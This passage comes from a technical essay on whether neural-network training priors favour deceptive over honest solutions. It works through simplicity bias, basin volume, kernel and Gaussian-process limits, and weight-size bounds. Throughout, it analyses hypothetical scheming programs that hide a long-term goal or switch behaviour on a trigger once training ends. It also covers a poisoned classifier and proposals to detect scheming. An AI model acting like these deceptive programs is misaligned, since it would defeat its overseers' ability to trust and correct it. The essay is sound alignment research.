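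The argument is the same as for the coding theorem, with the network in place of the universal machine. A function that random weights often produce can be given a short code. That code, together with a description of the architecture and the weight distribution, fully specifies the function. So if the architecture and distribution are simple to describe, a common function must be simple too.

But this is only an upper bound, so a simple function can still be rare, as XOR is for the single neuron. The bound also doesn't prove that a system favours any outputs over others, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that nobody has yet determined which systems do. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* gives a reason why simple but rare outputs should have little probability in total. The further an output falls below the bound,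 the simpler the inputs that produce it must be, and most inputs are complex. For a network, the inputs are the weights, so only unusually regular weights would produce these functions.

This affects the argument that the shortest program is deceptive. A short program guarantees a function high weight under the Solomonoff prior, but only raises the upper bound on its weight under the initialization prior. The derived-goal program's 180-bit advantage therefore may not carry over, since its function might be one of the simple functions that random initialization rarely produces.

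A sceptic argued in an online discussion that the theory explains little, because similar reasoning would apply to any machine-learning algorithm. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* with Mingard, disagreed. He said the argument requires many more weight settings than functions, a map from weights to functions that is simple compared with the functions themselves, and some bias in that map. But he accepted that the argument is loose and doesn't identify the mechanism. For example, it applies equally to every neural architecture, although different architectures clearly have different inductive biases. The sceptic still didn't find the argument compelling in itself, but thought the experiments showed it was probably mostly correct.

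### How architecture and weight scale change the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. They drew random weights for many architectures and recorded each network's output over a regular grid of inputs. They then measured the complexity of each output pattern in three ways, using its frequencies, its polynomial order and how well it compressed.

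Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. When Teney and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with tanh (an S-shaped curve) or sine functions, deeper networks and larger weights produced much more complex functions. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler. Multiplying internal signals together, as Transformers do in their attention layers, made the functions more complex, although random Transformers still produced simple sequences. The number of neurons per layer made no difference.

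They also built a network with no preference for low frequencies over high ones. Its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh networks to test whether the bias affects what trained networks learn. They again used functions of seven binary digits, this time with networks of ten layers of 40 neurons, and varied only the spread of the initial weights. They trained each network from 1,000 random initializations on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set.

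With a spread of 1, networks usually found functions simpler than the correct one. With a spread of 8, they usually found more complex ones, and they made many more errors when the correct function was simple. Networks with either spread did badly when the correct function was very complex. A learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

The networks with a spread of 8 were still strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about 2^80 times as many functions of 100 bits as of 20 bits. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, both groups have the same total probability. If each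 extra bit divides the probability by only 2^0.7, the 100-bit group as a whole is 2^24 (about 17 million) times as likely as the 20-bit group. With a spread of 1, the bias nearly offset the growth in the number of functions, so the total probability was roughly the same at each level of complexity.

### Does gradient descent follow the initialization prior?

For the largest comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. They used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, and counted each of the about 10^30 possible sets of answers on the test images as a separate function.

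They trained the network a million times with SGD. They also drew a million samples from an infinite-width approximation to random weights that fit the training data. The two sets shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each set. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling.

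For these common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. That is very close, given that the probabilities span many orders of magnitude, but SGD could still prefer one function over another by a few bits. Such a preference would be enough to decide between two solutions with nearly equal prior weight. The experiment also couldn't measure how often SGD finds functions with a probability far below one in a million, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD follows the prior for those too.

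The agreement also held for several variants of SGD, and adjusting the learning rate could compensate for the effect of batch size. A 2023 preprint of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* made a related prediction by multiplying the prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. This prediction captured the main trends in how complex the learned functions were.

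### Basin volume

Nobody can find P(f) for a large network by drawing weights at random and waiting for f to appear. But one can start from a trained network and ask how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes. The amount of weight space in which its behaviour or loss stays nearly the same is its basin volume. (Loss is the measure of error that training reduces.)

If the network is at a minimum of the loss, a quadratic approximation gives a simple estimate. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N measure how steeply the loss curves upward along N perpendicular directions. Moving a distance x in direction i raises the loss by about λᵢx²/2. The increase therefore stays below a tolerance ε up to a distance of √(2ε/λᵢ). The region is an ellipsoid with volume

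V ≈ V_N × √(2ε/λ₁) × … × √(2ε/λ_N),

where V_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions.

For two weights with curvatures of 2 and 200 and a tolerance of 0.01, the ellipse extends 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, so its area is about 0.003. If both curvatures were 2, the area would be ten times as large.

The estimate fails if any curvature is zero, because the ellipsoid then becomes infinitely long. This happens in real networks. For example, if a pixel is always blank, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the output. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) raises the separate concern that such estimates may miss how quickly the number of equivalent solutions grows as networks get wider. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of 40 different neurons has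 about 8 × 10^47 orderings, so together they have that many times the volume of any one ordering, a difference of 159 bits.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models with flat directions, describes how volume shrinks as the tolerance ε gets stricter. For small ε, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^q, where q is the local learning coefficient. If all N directions are curved, q is N/2. With ten weights, q would be 5, and dividing ε by 4 would divide the volume by 1,024. If only four of the ten directions were curved and the others had no effect, q would be 2, and the same change in ε would divide the volume by 16.

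### From volume to bits

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volume using the distribution from which the initial weights come. The volume of a region is then the probability that a random draw lands in it, which is finite even if the region extends forever in some directions. Its length in bits is

bits = −log₂(probability of the region).

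Suppose each weight starts with a random value between −1 and 1. If a weight must lie within an interval 0.25 wide, one draw in eight falls in that interval, so specifying the weight takes three bits. Specifying ten such weights takes 30 bits, and a weight that can have any value adds none.

This fits minimum description length, because a sender only has to specify the weights precisely enough for the receiver's network to behave correctly. Any set of weights in the region will do, and the sender can use the choice among them to transmit other information, so the unneeded precision doesn't add to the description length.

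Scherlis and Belrose doubt that SGD samples perfectly from the prior restricted to good solutions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would come close to this if the noise in its updates were constant and equally strong in every direction, but in real training the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose the weaker hypothesis that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume, even if SGD doesn't sample evenly within the region.

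They split the comparison between two regions A and B into two parts:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B].

Density is how often training ends in a region relative to the region's volume under the prior. For example, if a deceptive region had 2^20 times the volume of an honest one, but the honest region had 2^25 times the density, training would be 32 times as likely to end in the honest region. In one version of the hypothesis, differences in volume are usually larger than differences in density.

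### The rescaling objection

Researchers have often reported that flatter minima generalise better. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that most definitions of flatness depend on how the network is parameterised. The rescaling of neurons described earlier can make a minimum flatter or sharper by these definitions without changing a ReLU network's outputs.

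A network with one ReLU neuron has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v. If it must output 1 when the input is 1, its squared error is (uv − 1)². The steepest curvature is 4 at u = v = 1 and about 200 at u = 10 and v = 0.1, although the two networks compute the same function. Multiplying u and dividing v by the same large factor can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp.

Plain volume can change too. If a neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the same rescaling stretches the region tenfold in ten directions and shrinks it tenfold in one, so its volume grows by a factor of a billion.

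The reply is to measure volume against a fixed prior. If the same weights are described in different units, the prior's density changes to compensate, so the region keeps the same probability. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that the KL divergence between the learned weights and the prior, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, doesn't depend on how the weights are parameterized, whereas flatness does.

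Under a fixed prior, the volumes around equivalent networks can still differ. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten moves the network to another part of weight space, where a normal distribution centred on zero may have far less density. P(f) avoids this problem because it adds up the probability of all the weight settings that compute f.

Flatness also doesn't guarantee good generalisation. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that whether flatness led to good generalisation in two-layer ReLU networks depended on the data and the architecture. In some cases, it provably did. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalised badly, and training methods designed to find flat solutions generalised well in only some of these cases.

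### Measuring the volumes of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a network's volume by choosing random directions in weight space, finding how far the weights can move in each direction before the network's outputs change too much, and combining these distances. They measure the change by the average KL divergence from the original outputs, usually with a limit of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).

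The volume of a basin is hard to estimate because a few very long directions contribute most of it, and random samples hardly ever find them. Imagine an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the rest. Its volume is that of a ball with radius 10, but a typical random direction reaches the edge after about 1.4 units. An estimate based on typical directions would be too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that a common optimiser already collects during training. They still treat the basic estimate as a lower bound, and it is unclear how close the improved estimates are to the true volumes.

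They compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally. The other was "poisoned": its training also rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of images. It still did well on its ordinary training data but generalised worse. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, as they had predicted. The difference appeared even when they measured volume using ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. Earlier in training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, but the order switched at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

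This supports the idea that unnecessary learned behaviour reduces volume. But the comparison uses two lower bounds, and one could be further below its true value than the other.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the probability of drawing an equivalent network at random as one in 10^360,000,000. That probability corresponds to a code length of about 1.2 billion bits, while storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes only about one billion. So the true volume is much larger than the estimate, the initialization prior is an inefficient code for this network, or both.

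### What would give a deceptive solution more volume?

An honest and a deceptive network may belong to the same region if regions are defined only by answers on training inputs. This happens when one network can be gradually changed into the other without changing any of those answers. Comparing their volumes therefore requires defining the regions by what the networks do after training as well.

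A deceptive solution could have more volume if fewer of its weights needed precise values. Suppose each precise weight takes three bits, and the honest and deceptive networks share the same planner and world model. If the honest network needs 70 precise weights for the trained goal and the deceptive one needs ten for its own goal, the deceptive network has an advantage of 180 bits. But a single pass through a standard network has no loops, so the deceptive network needs extra weights to reason from its goal to the training task, unless it can reuse parts that the task already requires. If this reasoning needs 60 extra precise weights, the advantage disappears.

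The deceptive class could also have more volume because many different goals produce the same behaviour in training. If every setting of the ten goal weights gave the network a long-term goal that led it to cooperate, specifying those weights would take no bits instead of 30. If only one setting in eight did, it would take three bits. As with program length, this saving is limited, here to 30 bits.

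Carlsmith warns against confusing the claim that there are many possible deceptive models with the claim that each one uses a simpler algorithm. Both the number of deceptive models and the simplicity of each affect how much volume they occupy in weight space. Honest solutions may also come in many versions, for example if a model can pursue the trained goal through different internal mechanisms.

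The other two programs in the running example should have little volume. A lookup table needs precise weights for very many separate answers. In line with this, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* reports that the prior probability of a set of image labels fell by many orders of magnitude as more of the labels became random. The check-and-switch program needs everything the honest program does, plus weights for its test and its second goal. The poisoned classifier, a rough analogue, also learned extra behaviour for particular inputs, and its estimated volume was smaller.

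The derived-goal program has no such analogue in these experiments, because its bad behaviour comes from a simple goal rather than from extra rules for particular inputs. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. Detecting the derived-goal program would require much greater precision, because its 180-bit lead under the Solomonoff prior corresponds to 54 orders of magnitude, while individual samples from their method vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

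## Kernels and Gaussian processes: the prior of very wide networks

For most networks, nobody can write down the initialization prior exactly, but very wide networks are an exception. As the layers widen, the prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process (GP), which is determined entirely by its kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are.

### From random weights to a Gaussian process

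The output of a network with one hidden layer of N neurons is a bias plus a weighted sum of the neurons' values. If the weights are random, this sum has N independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution as N grows. The outputs on any list of inputs also approach a joint normal distribution, and a random function with this property is a Gaussian process (GP). Radford Neal made this argument for one hidden layer in the 1990s. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks by letting each layer in turn become infinitely wide. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) also proved convergence for deep networks under broad conditions.

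The average output is zero, so the kernel determines everything else. For one hidden layer it is

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))].

Here h(x) is the weighted sum that enters a hidden neuron, φ is the function the neuron applies to it, and E is the average over random weights. The output bias has variance σ_b², and each output weight has variance σ_w²/N. For a deeper network, one applies the formula again for each extra layer, using the previous layer's kernel to find the distribution of h.

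Given n training inputs x₁ to x_n, the GP's prediction for a new input x is a normal distribution with

mean = k(x)ᵀ (G + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (G + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x),

where

- k(x) is the column of similarities between x and each training input, and k(x)ᵀ is the same list as a row;
- G is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs;
- y is the column of training labels;
- σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, which is zero if they are exact;
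- I is the identity matrix, and ⁻¹ means the matrix inverse.

The inverse keeps two nearly identical training examples from counting twice. Suppose every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, and two training inputs with exact labels of +1 and −1 have a similarity of 0 to each other. A new input with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to them gets a prediction of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, with a variance of 1 − 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.27.

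Lee and his co-authors compared these predictions with ordinary trained networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. As the trained networks got wider, their accuracy came closer to the GP's. The networks also made more errors on inputs where the GP was more uncertain.

### Training in the lazy regime

The GP describes random networks that happen to fit the data. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that a different kernel describes gradient descent. When training corrects an error on input x′, it changes the weights, which also changes the output on other inputs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this side effect:

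Θ(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θ_p × ∂f(x′)/∂θ_p, over all weights θ_p,

where f(x) is the network's output. For the simple model f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂, this gives Θ(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. An update that raises the output at x = 3 by 10 units therefore raises it by 7 at x = 2 and lowers it by 2 at x = −1.

In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width it stays constant, because each neuron only has to change slightly. If a layer has 10,000 neurons with output weights of about ±0.01, a change of 0.01 in every neuron can change the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Wider layers need even smaller changes per neuron. Training in which the network's internal computations barely change is called lazy.

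If a lazy network trains on squared error until it fits every example, its final output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ (y − y₀),

where f₀(x) is its output before training, y₀ lists its initial outputs on the training inputs, and k(x) and G now contain values of Θ instead of K. Averaged over random initializations, this equals the mean prediction of a GP with kernel Θ and exact labels.

Even at infinite width, lazy training doesn't exactly follow the initialization prior. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) explain that the original GP kernel corresponds to training only the last layer, while the NTK corresponds to training all layers. They found that the NTK gives relatively more weight to complex functions than the GP kernel does.

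### Eigenfunctions and the order of learning

One can split a kernel into separate patterns:

K(x, x′) = Σ λᵢ ψᵢ(x) ψᵢ(x′).

Each eigenfunction ψᵢ is a pattern of outputs over the possible inputs, and no two of these patterns are correlated. The eigenvalue λᵢ measures how much weight the prior gives ψᵢ. A random function from the GP is a sum of all the eigenfunctions, each multiplied by an independent normal random number with variance λᵢ.

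During lazy training, the error along pattern i shrinks in proportion to e^(−λᵢt), where λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. Jacot and colleagues measured the two largest eigenvalues for 512 images of digits as 0.0457 and 0.00108. The error along the first pattern, which is nearly the same for every image, would halve in about 15 units of time, while the error along the second would take about 640.

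Slowly varying patterns usually have the largest eigenvalues. This is because the kernel makes outputs on similar inputs similar, whereas a rapidly oscillating pattern gives many similar inputs opposite outputs. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) approximates the eigenfunctions of a broad class of kernels by polynomials, using only the variances and correlations of the input data. The approximation is accurate enough to predict how kernel regression's error falls as the training set grows.

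The amount of data also limits how many patterns a kernel can learn. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define a pattern's learnability as the overlap between the pattern and what the kernel predicts after training on examples of it. It runs from 0 to 1, and is approximately

Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ),

where κ is the same for every pattern and falls as data accumulate. They prove that the learnabilities of all the patterns add up to at most n, the number of training examples. A kernel that is better at learning one pattern must therefore be worse at learning others. Their predictions matched trained networks with 500 neurons per layer on synthetic data and simple image tasks.

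### A short program that kernels find hard

Suppose the input is 20 binary digits, each written as +1 or −1. The parity of a chosen set of digits is their product, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1. Yang and Salman prove that for fully connected networks, these parities are the kernel's eigenfunctions when all inputs are equally likely. A parity's eigenvalue depends only on its degree, the number of digits it includes. Among odd degrees, and separately among even ones, the eigenvalue never increases with degree.

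Flipping one randomly chosen digit of a 20-digit input changes a 3-bit parity 15% of the time and a 10-bit parity half the time, so a kernel that favours similar outputs for similar inputs is worse suited to the 10-bit parity. There are also far more 10-bit parities, 184,756 in all. By symmetry, the kernel cannot favour one over the others, so it must divide its learnability equally among them.

| | 3-bit parity | 10-bit parity |
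|---|---|---|
| Number of parities of this degree | 1,140 | 184,756 |
| Bits needed to say which one | About 10 | About 17 |
| AND, OR and NOT gates that suffice | 8 | 36 |
| Examples a kernel needs for a squared error of 0.1 | At least 1,026 | At least 166,281 |

Always answering 0 gives a squared error of 1. The last row uses a theorem from *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025). To guarantee an average squared error of ε on every k-bit parity of d digits, a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε) × C(d, k) examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k digits from d. The theorem holds for any kernel, even if the learner chooses its training inputs before seeing any labels.

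The kernel needs about a sixth of all possible inputs to learn the 10-bit parity. Yet 30 random examples would usually be enough to identify it, because there are only about a million parities and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. The Solomonoff prior favours both parities because they have short programs, and a prior on circuit size favours both because they need few gates, but the kernel favours only the low-degree one. So a very wide lazy network may fail to learn a function that has a short program.

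The same limitation affects functions other than parities. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) notes that for inputs with d dimensions, a kernel that treats all directions alike needs about d^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ. With 1,000 dimensions, a million examples are enough only for quadratic terms. Learning higher-degree terms from the same number of examples requires either an architecture suited to the data or changes to the network's internal features.

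*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proves that feature learning can help. For certain input distributions, gradient descent on a two-layer network learns parities of a few digits that no method with fixed features can learn efficiently. But parities of many digits can still require many examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a guarantee that SGD can learn a parity of k digits from a number of examples proportional to d^(k−1). Doubling d therefore multiplies the number of examples by four for three digits, compared with about eight for a kernel, and by 512 for ten digits.

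### What a fixed kernel implies about deception

A kernel model has no separate goal, planner or world model. Apart from the contribution of the network's initial outputs, its output on a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on similarities between inputs. The kernel, the data and the initial outputs fully determine this output, so the number of bits needed to store a goal is irrelevant. Whether the model keeps doing the task after training depends on which training inputs the new situation resembles.

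This makes the check-and-switch program very unlikely. Suppose each input has 1,000 digits, each +1 or −1, and the trigger changes ten of them. If similarity is the average product of digits in the same position, an ordinary input and its triggered version have a similarity of 0.98. An output of +1 means doing the task, and −1 means pursuing the other goal. If the ordinary input has a training label of +1, the GP's prediction for the triggered version is 0.98, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The chance of a negative output is therefore about one in two million.

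The derived-goal program also behaves differently after training ends, and it can do so in situations unlike any in training. In those situations, the input to a kernel model has almost no similarity to any training example, so the model's output is close to its arbitrary initial output. The kernel model may fail badly, but there is no reason to expect it to pursue another goal competently.

A kernel can still generalise in an unwanted way. In the video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so a kernel that compares pixels would probably predict that the agent should still run right. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post from an alignment research programme, begins with this example and treats the NTK as a precise simplicity prior for such cases. But the post describes questions like "is this network deceptive?" as very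 hard to express in terms of eigenfunctions. Simon and colleagues suggest starting with a simpler problem, where a kernel could learn either the desired function or an undesirable "simpler" one.

The argument that a kernel involves no choice between goals holds only while the network's internal features stay fixed. To acquire a planner or a world model, a network has to change its hidden layers during training. A lazy network that lacks either one at initialization will not develop it, so the theory rules out capable honest agents as well as deceptive ones.

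### Where trained networks leave the kernel regime

A feature here is something that hidden neurons compute, such as whether a picture contains a curve. The post *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features* argues that a lazy network could use a car detector only if random initialization had already produced one. Such a network also gains little from earlier training on a related task, because its kernel stays the same. At infinite width, random sampling amounts to GP regression, which also learns no features. The post therefore gives reason to doubt that the close match between SGD and random sampling on simple image tasks will extend to harder ones.

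One commenter objected that a feature might be a combination of many neurons, which can change noticeably even if no single neuron does. The post's author replied that almost all combinations also stay nearly fixed, and that the kernel doesn't change in any case. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also argues that one can define features that evolve in the lazy regime.

Another objection, from the discussion of *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, is that a prior can predict behaviour correctly without describing features. Solomonoff's prior doesn't describe them either. On this view, the lack of feature learning matters only if it makes the kernel's predictions wrong.

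In some cases, training clearly changes the kernel. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares a network that predicts a temperature at which materials change their properties with two kernel models. The network's error was 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the NTK from the trained network and 21.7 kelvin with the NTK from random initialization. The kernel formula still worked well with the trained network's NTK, but the initial NTK would have been a poor guide to what the network learned.

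*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes this as typical of the feature-learning regime, in which the kernel moves towards the function the network is learning. Practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states more bluntly that learning through a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) partly disagrees, attributing at least some of the weak performance of infinitely wide models to plain SGD and reporting that a version based on the Adam optimiser closes the gap with ordinary networks.

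The regime depends on more than width. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) lists the initial size of the weights, the scale of the output layer and the learning rate among the other factors. A network can also change regime during training. Some researchers explain grokking as such a change, in which the network first memorises its training data while lazy, then generalises much later, once it learns features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests that the same network may be lazy for some eigenfunctions and not for others. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) notes that no theory of networks that learn features is as complete as the one for kernels.

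Kernel predictions may work better for fine-tuning, where developers train an existing language model further. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's NTK changed in size during fine-tuning but hardly changed in direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99 (1 would mean the same direction). *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can be from its kernel approximation when fine-tuning includes a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values.

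But the kernel in these cases comes from a model that has already learned features from a lot of text, so similarity can depend on concepts as well as individual digits or words. This weakens the argument against the check-and-switch program. Two inputs that differ in only ten of 1,000 digits could be very dissimilar under the new kernel if those ten digits indicate that training has ended. In the earlier calculation, reducing the similarity from 0.98 to 0.1 would raise the chance of a negative answer from one in two million to about 46%.

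## When properties of the weights measure program length or circuit size

Several theorems relate a network's weights to the length of a program or the size of a circuit. The simplest argument starts from weights that don't matter. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each with one of 16 possible values (four bits). A function needs ten of them to have particular values, and the other 990 can have any value. At least one setting in 2^40, or about a trillion, then computes the function. In general, a function that fixes m weights at q bits each has a share of weight space of at least

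2^-(qm).

If a function requires 20 of these weights to be fixed, its guaranteed share falls to 2^-80. Adding another 1,000 free weights changes neither figure. Both figures are only lower bounds, so the second function could be more common than the first if many other settings also compute it.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) illustrates the idea with a machine that reads strings of a fixed length and ignores everything after the first end marker. Suppose the strings are 1,000 bits long and all equally likely. A 20-bit program, including its marker, can be followed by any of 2^980 endings, so 2^-20 of all strings begin with it. For a 200-bit program, the fraction is 2^-200. The shorter program is therefore 2^180 times as probable, just as under the Solomonoff prior. This preference comes entirely from the ignored bits, because if the machine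 accepted only one string for each program, all programs would be equally probable. It appears only when one adds up the probabilities of all the strings that contain a program, since individual strings are equally likely.

### Random networks that copy a narrower one

In a real network, an unneeded neuron still affects the output unless some weights are set to cut it off, so those weights are constrained too. Buzaglo and colleagues count how many weights this takes. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network labels every example correctly, and they consider a wider "student" network of the same depth. Their procedure, Guess & Check, draws each student weight from Q equally likely values, including zero, and redraws the whole network until it fits the training data.

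Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have 100 inputs, one hidden layer and no biases. The teacher has five hidden neurons and the student has 1,000. The student computes the same function as the teacher if five of its neurons copy the teacher's 500 incoming and five outgoing weights, and the other 995 neurons have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 995 neurons can take any value. This fixes 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights. At four bits per weight, a random student computes the teacher's function with probability at least 2^-6,000.

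If p is that probability, a random student that fits N examples has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

For an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of failure, about 42,000 examples are enough. A standard bound that counts all 101,000 weights would require 2.8 million.

Guess & Check needs about 1/p draws to find a copy of the teacher, so the proof treats it as choosing from a list of about 2^6,000 candidates, all drawn without looking at the data. A candidate that is wrong 10% of the time has a probability of about 2^-6,400 of getting all 42,000 examples right. Even with 2^6,000 candidates, it is very unlikely that any candidate this inaccurate fits every example.

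The student's extra width matters more in deeper networks. Suppose the student has 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer and the teacher has ten. Between two hidden layers, the ten copied neurons must take no input from the other 990, so about 10,000 of the student's weights need specific values, compared with about 100 weights in the teacher. If each neuron also has a scaling factor, as in many practical networks, setting that factor to zero switches off the whole neuron, and the number of values to fix falls to about 2,100. Buzaglo and colleagues prove similar results for convolutional networks, and for two-layer networks with continuous weights if the data lie at least a certain distance from the teacher's decision boundaries.

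Nobody knows whether real tasks have teachers this narrow. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate that their bound would match the 25% error rate of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, if a teacher with about 159,000 weights existed. They can't directly check whether one exists, because ordinary training may fail to find such a small network even if it does.

These results show that the initialization prior gives substantial probability to functions that narrow networks can compute. This is closer to a preference for small circuits than for short programs, because an ordinary network generally needs separate weights for each step of a computation. The theorem describes a typical random solution, and SGD might favour unusual ones. But to generalise badly, SGD would have to favour a set of solutions whose share shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

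The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. A deceptive network and an honest one can both have zero error on those inputs, so the theorem doesn't establish which of them a random draw would produce.

### Small weights and short programs in looped networks

Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat proves that for one kind of network, the smallest weights that can compute a function are closely related to the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The network applies the same Transformer block repeatedly and gains one position of memory with each repetition. With no limit on repetitions or memory, it can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum, and the other arithmetic is exact.

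Measure the total size of the weights by adding up |θᵢ|^p, where θᵢ is the i-th weight and p is at least 1. (Ordinary weight decay corresponds to p = 2.) Then, as K(f) grows,

smallest total size / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000. This is the total size of 50,000 weights with the smallest nonzero value.

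The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. It turns a network into a program by removing the unused neurons and listing the nonzero weights. If there are n nonzero weights, locating each takes about log₂ n bits, so the list takes about n log₂ n bits, which is where the logarithm comes from. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries in a large matrix. A comparatively small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time, and the looped network then runs the program.

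The two bounds agree exactly only in the limit, and the construction approaches that limit slowly. With the matrix dimensions used in the proof, storing a million-bit program takes about 375,000 nonzero weights, more than seven times the 50,000 that the formula gives.

Suppose the honest and deceptive programs share a planner and world model that take a billion bits. According to the formula, the 180 bits that separate the stored-goal program from the derived-goal program correspond to about six of the smallest weights, out of about 33 million. Even a 0.001% error in the formula would exceed that difference. The invariance theorem allows an error of a fixed number of bits, but the formula's error can grow with the size of the program. The formula therefore supports a broad preference for short programs but does not rank two programs of nearly equal length.

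Musat's theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum. Under that assumption, minimising the training loss plus a weight penalty of the right strength would compress the data almost as well as the shortest two-part description. The right strength depends on the logarithm of that description's length.

Random weights don't give the same preference. Musat considers ever larger looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. Dividing a function's probability by a fixed factor for each unit of weight size doesn't give a proper prior either. Roughly 2^1,000 functions have a complexity near 1,000 bits, but their smallest networks have a size of only about 100 units. Halving the probability for each unit would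 therefore leave a total of about 2^900, and the total keeps growing with complexity. So in these networks, a link between the smallest weights and K doesn't turn the initialization prior into the Solomonoff prior.

Musat expects the result to hold for most looped networks that can run any program. A standard network with a fixed number of layers isn't one of them, but a language model can act as a loop by writing out its reasoning.

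### Choosing a prior that favours short programs

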